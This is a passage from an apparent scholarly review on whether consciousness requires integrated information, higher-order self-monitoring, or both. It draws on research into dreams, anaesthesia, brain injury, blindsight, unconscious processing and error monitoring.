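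Evidence from the brain is harder for higher-order theorists to explain. *The Experience Elicited by Hallucinogens Presents the Highest Similarity to Dreaming* links the dreamer's lack of insight to reduced activity in two prefrontal areas involved in metacognition. Boly, Seth and colleagues (2013), in *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals*, add that the frontal and parietal areas use less energy in ordinary REM sleep than in lucid dreaming. If higher-order representations depend on these prefrontal areas, one might expect ordinary dreams to be faint, but many are vivid. A higher-order theorist can answer that the remaining activity is enough, but then has to explain how much is needed. The theorist can also answer that the representations are somewhere else, but this weakens the case for the theory, because much of its support comes from studies of the prefrontal cortex.

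### How researchers measure metacognitive accuracy

Researchers can precisely measure one kind of reflection in people who are awake by asking them to make many simple judgements and say how confident they are in each. Two people may get the same number right and be equally confident on average, yet only one may tend to be more confident when right than when wrong.

The usual measure comes from signal detection theory, which treats each judgement as a response to a noisy internal signal. Suppose a person has to say which of two circles, left or right, contains more dots. The measure, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average signal when the left circle has more dots and the average signal when the right one does, in standard deviations. If d′ is 1 and the person favours neither side, they will be correct 69% of the time.

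An ideal observer would base confidence on the same signal. If this observer were highly confident whenever the signal was more than one standard deviation from the midpoint, it would be highly confident on 45% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. Real people's confidence often separates right answers from wrong ones less well. Meta-d′ is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the person's actual confidence ratings. The table gives invented examples of three people who all have a d′ of 1 and are right 69% of the time.

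| Meta-d′ ÷ d′ | Highly confident when right | Highly confident when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 45% | 22% |
| **0.5** | 38% | 26% |
| **0** | 32% | 32% |

Dividing by d′ matters because confidence is more informative in an easy task. Without this step, a person with sharp eyesight could appear to have better self-knowledge than someone who sees less well.

### Damage to the front of the brain

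Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, used this measure with seven patients who had lost tissue at the front of the prefrontal cortex in surgery for tumours or epilepsy. The comparison groups were 11 patients with temporal lobe damage and 19 healthy people. Participants saw two circles of about 50 dots each for 0.7 seconds, chose the one with more dots and rated their confidence. A program adjusted the difference in dot number so that everyone was right about 65% of the time.

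The prefrontal patients did not need a larger difference than the others, and their average confidence was similar. But their ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was 0.46, compared with 0.84 in the temporal lobe patients and 0.88 in the healthy group. They could discriminate the dots normally but were worse at telling when their answers were correct. In a second task, participants memorised lists of words, then chose which of two words they had seen before. The prefrontal patients' ratio in this task was 1.04, about the same as the healthy group's 1.09.

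Magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex can likewise impair metacognition and spare perception, according to *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*.

These results make it hard to argue that seeing something requires an accurate sense of how well one sees it. They do not show that people can see without any metacognition, because the patients' ratio was well above zero and their judgements about memory were normal. The group was also small, and the damage extended into other prefrontal areas.

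More importantly, nobody asked the patients how clearly they saw the dots. Fleming and colleagues say they did not design the study to investigate visibility or conscious access. They also cite an earlier experiment in which patients with prefrontal damage reported seeing briefly flashed stimuli less well, which higher-order theorists can cite as support. And a patient can represent himself as seeing dots while misjudging which circle has more. The damage would refute Rosenthal's theory only if it removed the representation of seeing and left the experience, and confidence ratings don't measure either.

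### Meditators' reports of minimal experience

Some experienced meditators describe states with almost no content. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger gathered reports from hundreds of people and calls such states minimal phenomenal experience, or "pure consciousness". According to *A Computational Model of Minimal Phenomenal Experience (MPE)* (2025), they seem to lack concepts, a sense of time and even a subjective point of view. They might therefore seem to be a clear case of experience without reflection.

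Meditators' reports of minimal experience suggest that it can still involve reflection. In these reports, many describe an intense awareness of being aware, which one compares to "seeing seeing". Metzinger distinguishes versions of this awareness with and without a "me" who is aware. The computational model accordingly represents minimal experience as a state in which a system makes very precise inferences about its own processing. On this account, one kind of reflection increases while the ordinary self-model fades.

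The reports are therefore evidence that experience does not require a sense of self. But they are biased on the question of whether it requires any reflection at all. People who have trained for years to observe their own minds are likely to notice awareness itself, whereas a state with no reflection might leave them nothing to remember or describe. The model cannot correct this bias because it is based on what meditators said.

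### A pulse and a compression algorithm

Researchers can use the perturbational complexity index (PCI) to compare conditions in which integration is higher or lower, although they cannot switch it off in a healthy person. Casali and colleagues (2013) introduced the PCI in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*.

A magnetic coil next to the head delivers a brief pulse that activates neurons in a small patch of cortex. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical response (EEG) over the next 300 milliseconds. The researchers repeat this many times, average the responses and estimate which parts of the cortex produced them. They then fill in a grid with a row for each location and a column for each moment, using 1 where the pulse evoked significant activity and 0 elsewhere.

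A compression algorithm measures how much information the grid contains. A sequence such as 01010101 compresses well because it repeats, while an irregular one needs a longer description. The researchers then adjust for the proportion of 1s so that a grid does not score highly just because the pulse evoked more activity.

The PCI can be low because the response to a pulse stays local or because many areas respond in nearly the same way. In one participant whom Casali and colleagues tested, a pulse during wakefulness set off varied activity in many areas, and the PCI was 0.51. The same pulse in deep sleep caused only a brief, local response, and the PCI was 0.21. A stronger pulse in deep sleep activated much of the cortex, but the areas responded so similarly that the grid compressed well, and the PCI was only 0.23.

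PCI therefore measures integration and variety together, so a low value does not by itself show that integration has been lost. Boly and colleagues report that some seizures cause unconsciousness while making activity across the brain more synchronised. During these seizures, parts of the brain may influence one another strongly without producing the varied activity that experience seems to need. Even if PCI matched consciousness perfectly, this would not show that integration, rather than variety, was the necessary part.

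### Values in sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury

Casali and colleagues made 208 measurements in 52 people. The participants included patients in a vegetative state, who have periods of wakefulness but show no sign of awareness, and minimally conscious patients, who show some signs of awareness. Two others had locked-in syndrome and were fully aware but could communicate only by moving their eyes up and down.

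| Condition | People | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| **Awake** | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| **REM sleep, with a dream report** | 1 | 0.46 |
| **Falling asleep** | 1 | 0.39 |
| **Partial sedation with propofol** | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| **Deep sleep** | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| **Midazolam, deep sedation** | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| **Propofol anaesthesia** | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| **Xenon anaesthesia** | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| **Vegetative state** | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
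| **Minimally conscious state** | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| **Locked-in syndrome** | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

The value for REM sleep is especially interesting because the sleeper was unresponsive but dreaming, though it comes from one person. Ketamine provides better evidence that the index does not just measure responsiveness. *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine* (Sarasso, Boly and colleagues, 2015) reports low values under propofol and xenon, and participants afterwards reported no experiences. Participants given ketamine were also unresponsive, but their values were high, and they later described long, vivid dreams.

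Researchers then needed a cut-off to use with patients who could not report whether they were conscious. The validation study, *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016), began with 150 healthy people and brain-injured patients who could say whether they had been conscious. A single cut-off, given as 0.31 in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, classified all of them correctly in both conscious and unconscious conditions. A perfect score is weaker evidence when the cut-off was chosen using the same data, so the researchers then applied it to other patients. It classified 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients as conscious.

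An independent group of patients gave similar results. In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients scored above the cut-off. So did 4 of 11 patients who seemed unaware, compared with 9 of 43 in the validation study. These patients may be conscious but unable to show it. This is plausible because Boly and colleagues report that about a fifth of vegetative patients can follow instructions that need no movement, such as imagining a game of tennis during a brain scan. But without reports from the high scorers, nobody can confirm that they have experiences, so their scores may instead be errors.

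These results are good evidence that, in humans, consciousness is associated with a complex response to stimulation. But PCI is only a proxy for Φ, and deep sleep and anaesthesia also impair global broadcast and self-monitoring, so experience may have disappeared because of one of those impairments rather than reduced integration.

The proxies do not always agree either. In *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses* (2020), Farnes, Juel and colleagues gave ten volunteers a dose of ketamine too small to anaesthetise them. The drug made their spontaneous brain activity more diverse but did not raise their PCI.

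### Dreams during propofol sedation

The validation of PCI relied on the assumption that people who reported no experience were unconscious. However, they may have had experiences and forgotten them, especially under propofol, which impairs memory.

Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025), in *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*, tried to reduce this problem by waking people while they were still receiving the drug. They sedated 20 volunteers with propofol so deeply that it took a hard squeeze of the shoulder and a loud call of their name to rouse them. They did this up to three times per person and asked immediately after each awakening what the volunteer had experienced.

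Of 52 awakenings, 23 produced no usable answer. Volunteers reported experiences in 24 of the other 29 and no experience in 5. One said they had been part of a wolf pack. Yet average scores on a faster variant of PCI, which has a different scale, had fallen from 54 in wakefulness to 22 under sedation. Scores before reports of experience were no higher than those before reports of no experience.

If the volunteers' reports are right, a person can be conscious despite low complexity. *Dreaming during anaesthesia* (Sikka, Hu and Heifets, 2026), a review of 157 studies with 87,866 participants, gives further reason to take this possibility seriously. Rates of dream recall were often 40–80% in experiments, but typically only 3–8% in large clinical trials. Recall was higher when people were interviewed immediately after waking, so a patient who remembers nothing several hours after surgery may still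 have dreamed.

The comparison within sedation is much less secure than the overall drop from wakefulness. Five reports of no experience are too few to rule out a difference. The researchers also calculated the PCI variant from about ten minutes of recording that ended a minute before the awakening, so someone could have started or stopped dreaming in the meantime. They cite a study of natural sleep by Nieminen and colleagues in which the response to a pulse just before waking differed according to whether the sleeper reported an experience, but responses to earlier pulses did not.

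Confabulation is another possibility, since propofol can make people talkative. Bajwa and colleagues tested for it by asking the volunteers which countries a list of real and invented cities were in, and the volunteers rarely made up an answer. Perhaps low complexity goes with weaker experience rather than no experience. But a study of lighter non-REM sleep found no robust relation between the complexity of spontaneous brain activity and how diverse or vivid people's dreams were.

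Dream reports from sedated people with low integration scores don't show that experience can occur without integration. A sedated brain still has billions of interacting neurons, and a measure that compresses EEG signals may miss the interactions that matter. But if proponents of IIT attribute low scores to an insensitive measure whenever people report dreams, then low scores in people who report nothing are weaker evidence that integration is necessary.

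### Loss of synergy under anaesthesia

Synergy is a more specific form of integration than PCI measures. Two sources are synergistic when together they provide information that neither provides alone, as A and B do in the XOR pair.

*A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* studied brain scans of people under propofol and of patients with disorders of consciousness. It identified a group of brain regions that gather synergistic information from specialised areas. When people lost consciousness, these regions integrated less information, and this reduction reversed when they recovered.

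This fits the view that experience needs some parts of the brain to carry information jointly, and the recovery makes it less likely that lasting differences between people explain the result. But the scans recorded spontaneous activity, so they show statistical relationships between regions, not how one region affects another. Propofol also weakens many other processes. The Oslo volunteers often reported dreams under the same drug, so a participant who stops responding may still be having experiences.

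### One mind or two after split-brain surgery

Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres connecting the left and right hemispheres of the cortex. The operation greatly reduces integration between the hemispheres but leaves each hemisphere highly integrated.

Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others began testing split-brain patients in the 1960s. When a picture appeared on the left, the visual information went to the right hemisphere, while speech in most people depends on the left hemisphere. Many patients said they had seen nothing, yet their left hand, which the right hemisphere mainly controls, could often pick out the matching object. Sperry concluded that each hemisphere had a consciousness of its own.

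In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues disputed this after testing two patients. The patients could indicate that a stimulus was present wherever it appeared, in words or with either hand, but they could not compare a stimulus on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery had divided perception without creating two conscious perceivers. Critics can reply that one hemisphere may pick up cues from the other's movements, or that the remaining connections below the cortex carry simple information, such as whether something has appeared.

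IIT predicts two separate experiences in a split-brain patient if each hemisphere is more irreducible than the two together. Firm evidence that the patient has a single consciousness would therefore count against the theory, unless the remaining connections kept the hemispheres in one complex. On Rosenthal's account, the patient's experience could seem unified if a single higher-order thought was about what both hemispheres perceived, but that thought would also need connections to both hemispheres.

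Neither answer would show that experience can occur without integration, because nobody doubts that at least one well-integrated hemisphere supports experience. The patients can help to settle how much integration a unified experience requires. They have not settled it yet, because verbal reports show what the speaking part of the brain can access, but not whether there is a second subject that cannot speak.

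### Does self-modelling fail first?

If reflection depends on integrated experience but not the reverse, reflection should be more fragile. King and Gray (2026) propose a similar hypothesis, ordered vulnerability, in *Organizational transitions in awareness*. As a person falls asleep or goes under anaesthesia, self-modelling should often fail before integrated experience does, and as the person wakes, experience should often return first. Self-modelling here includes a model of the body, but also confidence, awareness of errors, a sense of having caused one's own actions, and a sense of oneself as continuing over time.

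King and Gray's reason is that self-modelling requires a person to keep track of their own internal states over time, in addition to having a coherent experience of the world. Ordinary dreams fit this pattern, but King and Gray collected no data and present dreams as a way to test the hypothesis, not as proof of it.

In one proposed test, researchers would follow people from wakefulness through light sedation, loss of responsiveness and stable anaesthesia, then to full recovery. At each stage, they would use measures such as EEG complexity and later dream reports as evidence of experience. They would assess self-modelling with confidence ratings, judgements about who caused an action, and questions about where and who the person is. The results would count against the hypothesis if the two sets of measures consistently rose and fell together, or if self-modelling survived while experience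 broke down.

The proposed test is biased towards the predicted result. People have to respond to rate their confidence, but researchers can record their EEG without a response. Measures of self-modelling would therefore disappear when people stopped responding, even if self-modelling continued. The EEG measure also has a problem, because in the Oslo results EEG complexity fell sharply in people who later reported dreams. Waking participants at several stages and asking about their experiences and sense of self would help, although waking them might restore some of the self-modelling that the researchers wanted to measure.

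King and Gray also allow for many exceptions. The order may reverse in some illnesses, for instance, and people may keep metacognition for one kind of task while losing it for another, as with the prefrontal patients who judged their memory accurately but their perception poorly. These allowances are reasonable, but they mean a few contrary cases could not refute the hypothesis. It needs a prediction about how often the order should hold and on which measures.

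King and Gray do not think all experience requires higher-order representation. If self-modelling clearly returned later than experience, that would support them against anyone who thinks experience requires confidence or a sense of self. Rosenthal could still say that the unconscious thought "I am seeing something" returned with the first experience, since a person can have that thought without knowing how reliable their sight is or what day it is.

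## Can integration and self-monitoring happen unconsciously?

People who dream under sedation while their brains score low for integration help show whether integration is necessary for experience. To show that integration or self-monitoring is not sufficient, researchers need the opposite case, in which a brain clearly integrates information or monitors itself but the person has no corresponding experience. People in experiments that look for such cases are awake and have other experiences, so the question is about a single content, such as a word that disappears too quickly to see, or a single event, such as a slip of the finger.

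### Combining things that people do not see

Researchers can hide a picture by flashing it for a few hundredths of a second and following it with a scrambled pattern, called a mask. They then look for signs that the brain combined parts of what the person did not see. *Unconscious Processing of Facial Emotional Valence Relation* defines unconscious integration as producing a new representation from two or more unconsciously processed ones. It cites an experiment by Lin and Murray in which people responded faster when two unseen shapes matched than when they differed. Neither shape alone could have caused this difference, so the participants' brains must have compared them.

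Other researchers have reported unconscious integration of several words, and of letters across senses, although the effect across senses appeared only after conscious exposure. But Palgi, Bester-Arest and colleagues (2025), in *Object relations are processed with, but not without, awareness*, point out that later studies challenged or failed to replicate many claims of unconscious high-level integration.

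Palgi and colleagues ran five experiments. In the first two, they flashed a pair of objects that either go together, such as a camera and a tripod, or do not, such as fireworks and chewing gum. Participants then judged whether the objects in a second, clearly visible pair were related. If their brains had registered the relation in the first pair, a second pair of the same kind should have been easier to judge. The table gives the average response times.

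| | Second pair of the same kind | Second pair of the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| **First pair visible (12 people)** | 1,419 ms | 1,583 ms |
| **First pair hidden (25 people)** | 1,415 ms | 1,414 ms |

For the hidden pairs, the researchers counted only trials in which participants said they saw nothing. On those trials, participants guessed correctly whether the hidden objects were related 51% of the time, about chance. The response times were about 34 times more probable if the hidden pair had no effect than if it had one.

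The second pair faded in over two seconds, which may have been too slow to catch a brief unconscious effect, so Palgi and colleagues also recorded brain activity. When participants could see the pairs, unrelated objects evoked a different electrical response from related ones between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds after they appeared. Hidden pairs produced no such difference, even in an experiment with 45 people, a weaker mask and the most strongly related objects. However, participants in that experiment guessed the relation very slightly better than chance (d′ = 0.12), so the hidden pictures may have had some effect.

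The mixed results might be compatible if the need for consciousness depends on the scale of integration. *Windows of Integration Hypothesis Revisited* (Hirschhorn, Kahane and colleagues, 2021) examines the idea that conscious access lets the brain integrate information over longer times, larger distances and more distant meanings. *Investigating the relationship between subjective perception and unconscious feature integration* (Vogelsang, Menétrey and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that unconscious integration can still span quite a long time, with the visual system combining features over as much as 450 milliseconds.

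Even small-scale unconscious integration challenges the simple claim that integration is sufficient for consciousness. If the brain can compare two shapes that a person does not see at all, then comparing contents is not sufficient for experiencing them. Researchers have not found unconscious integration on a larger scale, but this does not show that larger-scale integration is sufficient for consciousness, because consciousness may be what makes such integration possible.

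### Hemineglect and a half-seen rectangle

People with hemispatial neglect have damage to one side of the brain and are unaware of things on the opposite side. Those with damage on the right may behave as though the left half of their surroundings were missing. Brogaard, Chomanski and Gatzia (2020) argue in *Consciousness and information integration* that such patients integrate information without experiencing it, and that integrated information theory is therefore wrong that integrating information is sufficient for consciousness.

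Their best-known example comes from a 1988 study by John Marshall and Peter Halligan. Patients saw two pictures of a house, one with flames on the neglected side. They reported no difference between the pictures but consistently preferred to live in the house that wasn't burning. This suggested that their brains had recognised the fire and what it meant for living there. Later studies failed to replicate the result, and other researchers proposed that patients were responding to simpler features, such as the picture's symmetry.

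Brogaard and colleagues rely more on later experiments. In one, neglect patients were better at finding words for animals after the word "dog" had appeared on their neglected side. A word that only looked or sounded like the target did not help. In another, fearful faces on the neglected side evoked activity in brain areas involved in emotion, whether or not the patient reported seeing a face. These results are more convincing than the burning house result, because reading "dog" requires the brain to bind letters together, and recognising fear requires it to bind together parts of a face.

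They also discuss amodal completion, in which the visual system fills in parts of an object that are missing from the image on the retina. Four black discs, each with a wedge cut out, can look like four whole discs partly covered by a bright white rectangle, but nobody sees the rectangle if the two discs on one side are covered up. Patrik Vuilleumier and Theodor Landis asked neglect patients to mark the middle of such a figure. The patients denied seeing the two discs on their neglected side, but they marked the middle as if they saw the whole rectangle.

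This is good evidence that unseen discs can affect what a patient sees. It is weaker evidence against the claim that integration is sufficient for consciousness, because the patient apparently experiences the resulting rectangle, at least in part, and only some of the integrated information stayed unconscious. The word "dog" is a better counterexample because the patient reports nothing of the word, neither its letters nor its meaning.

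### Corrections that typists do not report

Dehaene and colleagues used a typist who slows down after an unnoticed mistake as an example of self-monitoring (C2) without global availability (C1). In *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, Pinet and Nozari (2022) tested whether typists can also correct a mistake without noticing it. In two studies, they asked people to type seven- or eight-letter words within 1.8 seconds of hearing them and then say whether they had made an error. The first study's instructions stressed that corrected errors still counted.

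In the first study, the typists used the backspace key in 900 of the words with errors but denied making an error in 173 of them (19%). In the second study, they had to type out "yes" or "no", which made accidental denials less likely, but they still denied an error in 394 of 3,817 such words (10%). When the researchers then asked directly whether they had tried to correct anything, the typists again said no in 241 of the 394 cases.

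Perhaps the typists noticed their corrections and forgot them a second later. Pinet and Nozari reasoned that people remember the beginnings and ends of sequences best, so forgotten corrections should cluster in the middle of words. The unreported corrections did not cluster there, which makes forgetting of this kind unlikely. A typist concentrating on the next letter could still forget a correction anywhere in a word. The typists also claimed to have tried to correct 825 words in which they had never pressed the backspace key, which is another reason to doubt their reports.

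The timing also supports an unconscious process. Typists pressed the backspace and the replacement key slightly faster when they did not report the correction, with no clear difference in timing for the rest of the word. Pinet and Nozari suggest that the brain can swap a wrong letter for the next most active candidate before the typist attends to the error. This is plausible, and it requires the brain to detect that the finger pressed the wrong key, but not to represent anything about the typist's perceptions or thoughts.

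### The brain's response to unnoticed errors

An electrical response called the error negativity peaks over the front and middle of the scalp within about a tenth of a second of a mistake. In 2001, Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found that it was just as large after unreported errors as after reported ones. Many researchers took this to mean that the brain registers errors unconsciously. Shalgi and Deouell (2013), in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, count eleven studies that replicated the result and six that found a larger response to errors people were aware of.

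They think the conflict arose because participants had partly noticed some of the "unnoticed" errors. A cautious person may suspect a mistake but not report it. In their own experiment, participants said after each response whether it had been right, then bet money on that judgement. When people made an error but bet heavily that they had been right, the error negativity was no larger than after correct responses.

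The result undermines the claim that the error negativity is equally large with and without awareness. But selecting errors that people were sure they had not made may also select errors that their brains failed to detect. *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* raises the possibility that the process behind the error negativity triggers awareness when it is strong enough, in which case it could occur unconsciously when it is weaker.

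People can also notice a mistake without an error negativity. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, asked people to identify the middle letter in a row and ignore the letters on either side, which always called for a different answer. On a third of trials, a mask replaced the middle letter from the start. Participants who gave the answer for the outer letters on these trials could work out that it was wrong without knowing the right answer. Most participants could report these errors, although the errors produced no error negativity.

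Experiments by Lucie Charles and colleagues provide better evidence for unconscious monitoring. People detected their own errors better than chance even when the stimuli were subliminal. *Working Memory and Consciousness* adds that people with schizophrenia were impaired at monitoring errors on stimuli they saw, but not on stimuli they did not see. This suggests two monitoring systems, one of which can work without experience of the stimulus. If so, monitoring whether one's answer was right is not sufficient for experiencing the stimulus.

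### What blindsight patients know about their guesses

People with blindsight generally do not seem to know which of their guesses about unseen things are right. If they did, they would be evidence that self-monitoring is not sufficient for consciousness.

Most of the evidence comes from a patient known as GY. *Post-decision wagering* (Persaud, 2009) describes an experiment in which GY made visual judgements and then bet 1 or 2 units of money on each. Since he was right more often than not, he would have won the most by always betting 2. In his blind field, he bet high after only 48% of his correct answers, according to *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* adds that even when GY is confident, his confidence is a poor guide to whether he is right. His d′ (how well he tells stimuli apart) is relatively good,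 but his meta-d′ (how well his confidence tracks his accuracy) is very low.

Self-monitoring and visual experience seem to fail together in blindsight, as a higher-order theorist would expect. Yoshiaki Ko and Hakwan Lau have explained the main features of blindsight as the result of poor metacognition. *Deflating inflation* objects that Ko and Lau assume without argument that confidence ratings reveal what a patient's visual experience is like.

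*Natural statistics* simulated damage to early vision by training an artificial neural network to make visual judgements with confidence ratings, then reducing the activity of its first layer to 1% of normal. The network could still tell the images apart fairly well, but its confidence no longer tracked its accuracy. Damage to early vision may therefore be enough to cause poor metacognition. If the same damage separately removes visual experience, then experience and accurate metacognition could disappear together without either depending on the other.

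Bets are also an imperfect measure of what people know. Suppose someone is 60% sure of an answer and minds losing money twice as much as they enjoy winning it. A bet of 1 is worth 0.6 − (2 × 0.4) = −0.2 to them, and a bet of 2 is worth −0.4, so they will bet low even though they think they are probably right. The study of loss aversion found that changing the stakes could make the same kind of knowledge look more or less conscious. *Absence of advantageous wagering does not mean that awareness is fully abolished* (2010) reaches the conclusion stated in its title, and Anil Seth argues in *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness* that bets do not measure awareness directly.

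The reverse of blindsight also occurs. In *Blind Insight*, Scott, Dienes and colleagues (2014) asked 450 people to judge whether stimuli followed a set of rules. Some did no better than chance, yet they were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Confidence can evidently depend on information that does not affect the judgement, so it does not simply reflect how well someone perceives or knows something.

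### When people do not report an experience

Almost all this evidence has the same weakness. Researchers infer that a person had no experience because the person did not report one, but people may have weak experiences that they do not report.

Signal detection theory shows how this could happen. Suppose a faint stimulus raises a person's internal signal by one standard deviation, and the person says "I saw it" only if the signal is at least two standard deviations above its average level without a stimulus. They will report the stimulus on 16% of the trials when it appears. But if they have to choose which of two places it appeared in, and pick the place with the stronger signal, they will be right 76% of the time. This looks like blindsight, although the person may have had a faint experience on every trial.

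*The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence for and against this explanation. One patient was accurate only when she reported at least a weak experience on a four-point scale, and she gave her weakest positive ratings on trials she would otherwise have called guesses. Some patients do better when researchers ask whether they are "aware" of a stimulus than when they ask whether they "see" it. According to *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, GY's bias towards answering "no" disappeared when he was told to guess.

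However, a cautious threshold does not seem to explain everything. Patients do better at choosing between two options than at saying whether a stimulus appeared, even after researchers correct mathematically for the difference between the tasks. GY could report which way an arrow pointed in his blind field, but he performed at chance when he had to give the opposite answer. If he had faintly experienced the arrow, one might expect him to be able to reverse his answer. The result favours unconscious vision, although an experience might be too weak to make the reversal possible.

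The available answers also affect what patients report. Derrien and colleagues describe a scale that includes "I felt something" as well as "I saw something". Half of one group of patients using this scale accurately reported feeling that something was there, although they could not visually detect or identify it on forced-choice tests. Researchers still debate whether this "blindsense" is a distinct condition, but a patient who denies seeing something may not be denying all experience of it.

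Stricter tests do not remove the problem. Researchers can require participants to perform at chance when guessing about a masked stimulus, as Palgi and colleagues did. This makes it less likely that participants experienced the stimulus, but a mask that strong may also weaken the signal so much that there is little left to integrate. A more lenient test preserves more of the signal but makes it more likely that participants had a weak experience of the stimulus. *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy Reveals No Influence of Metacognitive Awareness* notes that it is difficult to prove that anyone is completely unaware of a stimulus they can accurately discriminate, and that early attempts to produce something like blindsight in healthy people were hard to replicate.

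### How integrated information theory can respond

Proponents of IIT can say that joining two contents is not the kind of integration their theory is about. On their view, a patient will not experience the word "dog" if the process that joins its letters takes place outside the patient's main complex, the set of units with the most integrated information (Φ).

Brogaard and colleagues consider a different reply, that unconscious information is not integrated enough. They object that IIT treats consciousness as a matter of degree, so a little integration should produce a little experience. They also reject the suggestion that neglect patients have faint experiences on the neglected side, because the patients don't report any. The objection about degrees does not work against the reply based on the complex, because under the exclusion postulate a process outside the main complex can be somewhat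 integrated and still contribute nothing to the patient's experience.

This defence is principled, because proponents derived the exclusion postulate from the claim that every experience has definite limits, rather than adding it to deal with neglect. The distinction also answers an argument that consciousness does not require integration. Anne Treisman showed people coloured letters for half a second and found that they could estimate how many were blue, or how many were Xs, but not how many were blue Xs. Brogaard and colleagues conclude that people can experience colours and shapes without integrating them. A proponent of IIT can reply that the colours and shapes still appeared together in one experience, even if the person did not know which colour went with which shape.

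If the neurons that process the word are irreducible and do not overlap with the main complex, they may form a small complex of their own. The theory would then have the strange implication that there is an experience associated with the word that does not belong to the patient. The patient's denial could not be evidence against this, so the defence keeps integration sufficient only by adding another experience that nobody can report.

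The theory is easier to test inside the main complex. Since it identifies experience with the complex's current cause-effect structure, a stimulus that changes the state of neurons there should change the person's experience, if only slightly. When GY detected motion in his blind field, a visual motion area was active on the damaged side of his brain. This area is towards the back of the cortex, where Tononi and Boly expect the complex to be. If GY did not experience the motion, this would be a problem for the theory. A proponent could answer that the injury had disconnected the area from the complex, or that GY had a faint experience, as he sometimes reported. Nobody can check the first answer without calculating Φ for his brain. It would leave the theory testable only if proponents specified which areas belonged to the complex before they knew what the patient could report.

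### How higher-order theory can respond

Higher-order theorists can accept that self-monitoring is sometimes unconscious, since the higher-order thoughts in Rosenthal's theory are usually unconscious. A counterexample to their view would have to be a person who has the thought "I am seeing a dog" but no experience of seeing one.

The typists do not fit this description, because their error signals represent a finger hitting the wrong key, not the typists themselves as being in a mental state. Even when people detect their own errors in judging subliminal stimuli, their brains may represent only that an answer was probably wrong, not that they are seeing something.

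This defence is also principled, because higher-order theorists need the same distinction to explain why a simple device that monitors a light sensor is not conscious. But it limits the evidence they can use for their theory. If they dismiss good error detection without experience as the wrong kind of self-monitoring, they cannot cite GY's failure to know when he is right in blindsight as support, unless there is a reason to think that confidence, but not error detection, depends on representing oneself as seeing.

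The transitivity principle makes it harder for higher-order theorists than for proponents of IIT to appeal to hidden experiences, because it implies that people are at least somewhat aware of every experience they have. They may still be too cautious to report a faint one.

A test would therefore have to look for a brain signal that represents a state as a perception. One candidate is the signal that lets people tell seeing something from imagining it. Researchers could first identify this signal when people see or imagine the same picture, then look for it when a masked picture appears and people are confident that they saw nothing. If the signal reliably represented the masked picture as something the person was seeing, higher-order theorists would have to explain why there was no experience. They could still deny that the signal was a thought about oneself, so the test would be fair only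 if both sides agreed beforehand on what such a thought would look like in the brain.

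## How do theories that require both join them?

If the brain can integrate information and monitor itself unconsciously, neither process is always enough for experience. Several theorists think experience needs both, but they argue more from what experience is like than from experiments on unconscious processing.

### Unity and subjectivity

The general argument starts from two features of experience, unity and subjectivity. Unity means that people experience an "undivided whole", as *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) puts it in explaining IIT. Joseph Levine illustrates subjectivity with someone looking at a ripe tomato. The qualitative character of the experience is what it is like, including its redness. Its subjective character, which every experience has, is the fact that it is like anything at all for that person.

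Integration is supposed to explain the unity of experience, and reflection its subjectivity. Since every experience is both unified and subjective, every experience would need both integration and reflection.

The conclusion does not follow, because one property can explain two features. A ball's roundness explains both why it rolls and why it looks the same from every side. Supporters of integration and supporters of reflection each claim that their property explains both features of consciousness. Rosenthal explains unity by a single higher-order thought about many states, and proponents of IIT explain why an experience exists "for itself" by the way the units of a complex affect one another. Both explanations are incomplete, but the argument works only if both fail.

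If "for someone" means only that every experience has a subject, it is unclear why the subject must represent anything. In *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, Uriah Kriegel (2007) starts from the stronger claim that people are aware of all their conscious states. Dretske denied this, so Kriegel needs an argument for it.

Levine describes an argument from a later book of Kriegel's. We seem to know that every experience has subjective character, but introspection could not have taught us this, because introspecting makes us aware of an experience and so might add the feature we were looking for. Kriegel concludes that subjective character must already be part of what we experience. Levine replies that on Rosenthal's theory, introspection adds a third-order representation and reveals a second-order one that was already there. But someone who agrees with Dretske can say that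 introspection created the second-order representation, so the argument from unity and subjectivity will mainly persuade people who already accept the transitivity principle.

### Kriegel's complex states

In Rosenthal's theory, a perception and the thought about it are two separate states, but Kriegel argues that awareness of a conscious state is part of that state. Someone who is glad that the weather is nice also believes that it is nice, but the belief is built into the gladness and is not a further mental act. Similarly, a driver's awareness of seeing a red light would be built into the seeing. In the later book, Kriegel compares this awareness to peripheral vision. The driver attends to the light and is only peripherally aware of seeing it. Introspection begins when the driver's attention shifts from the light to the seeing.

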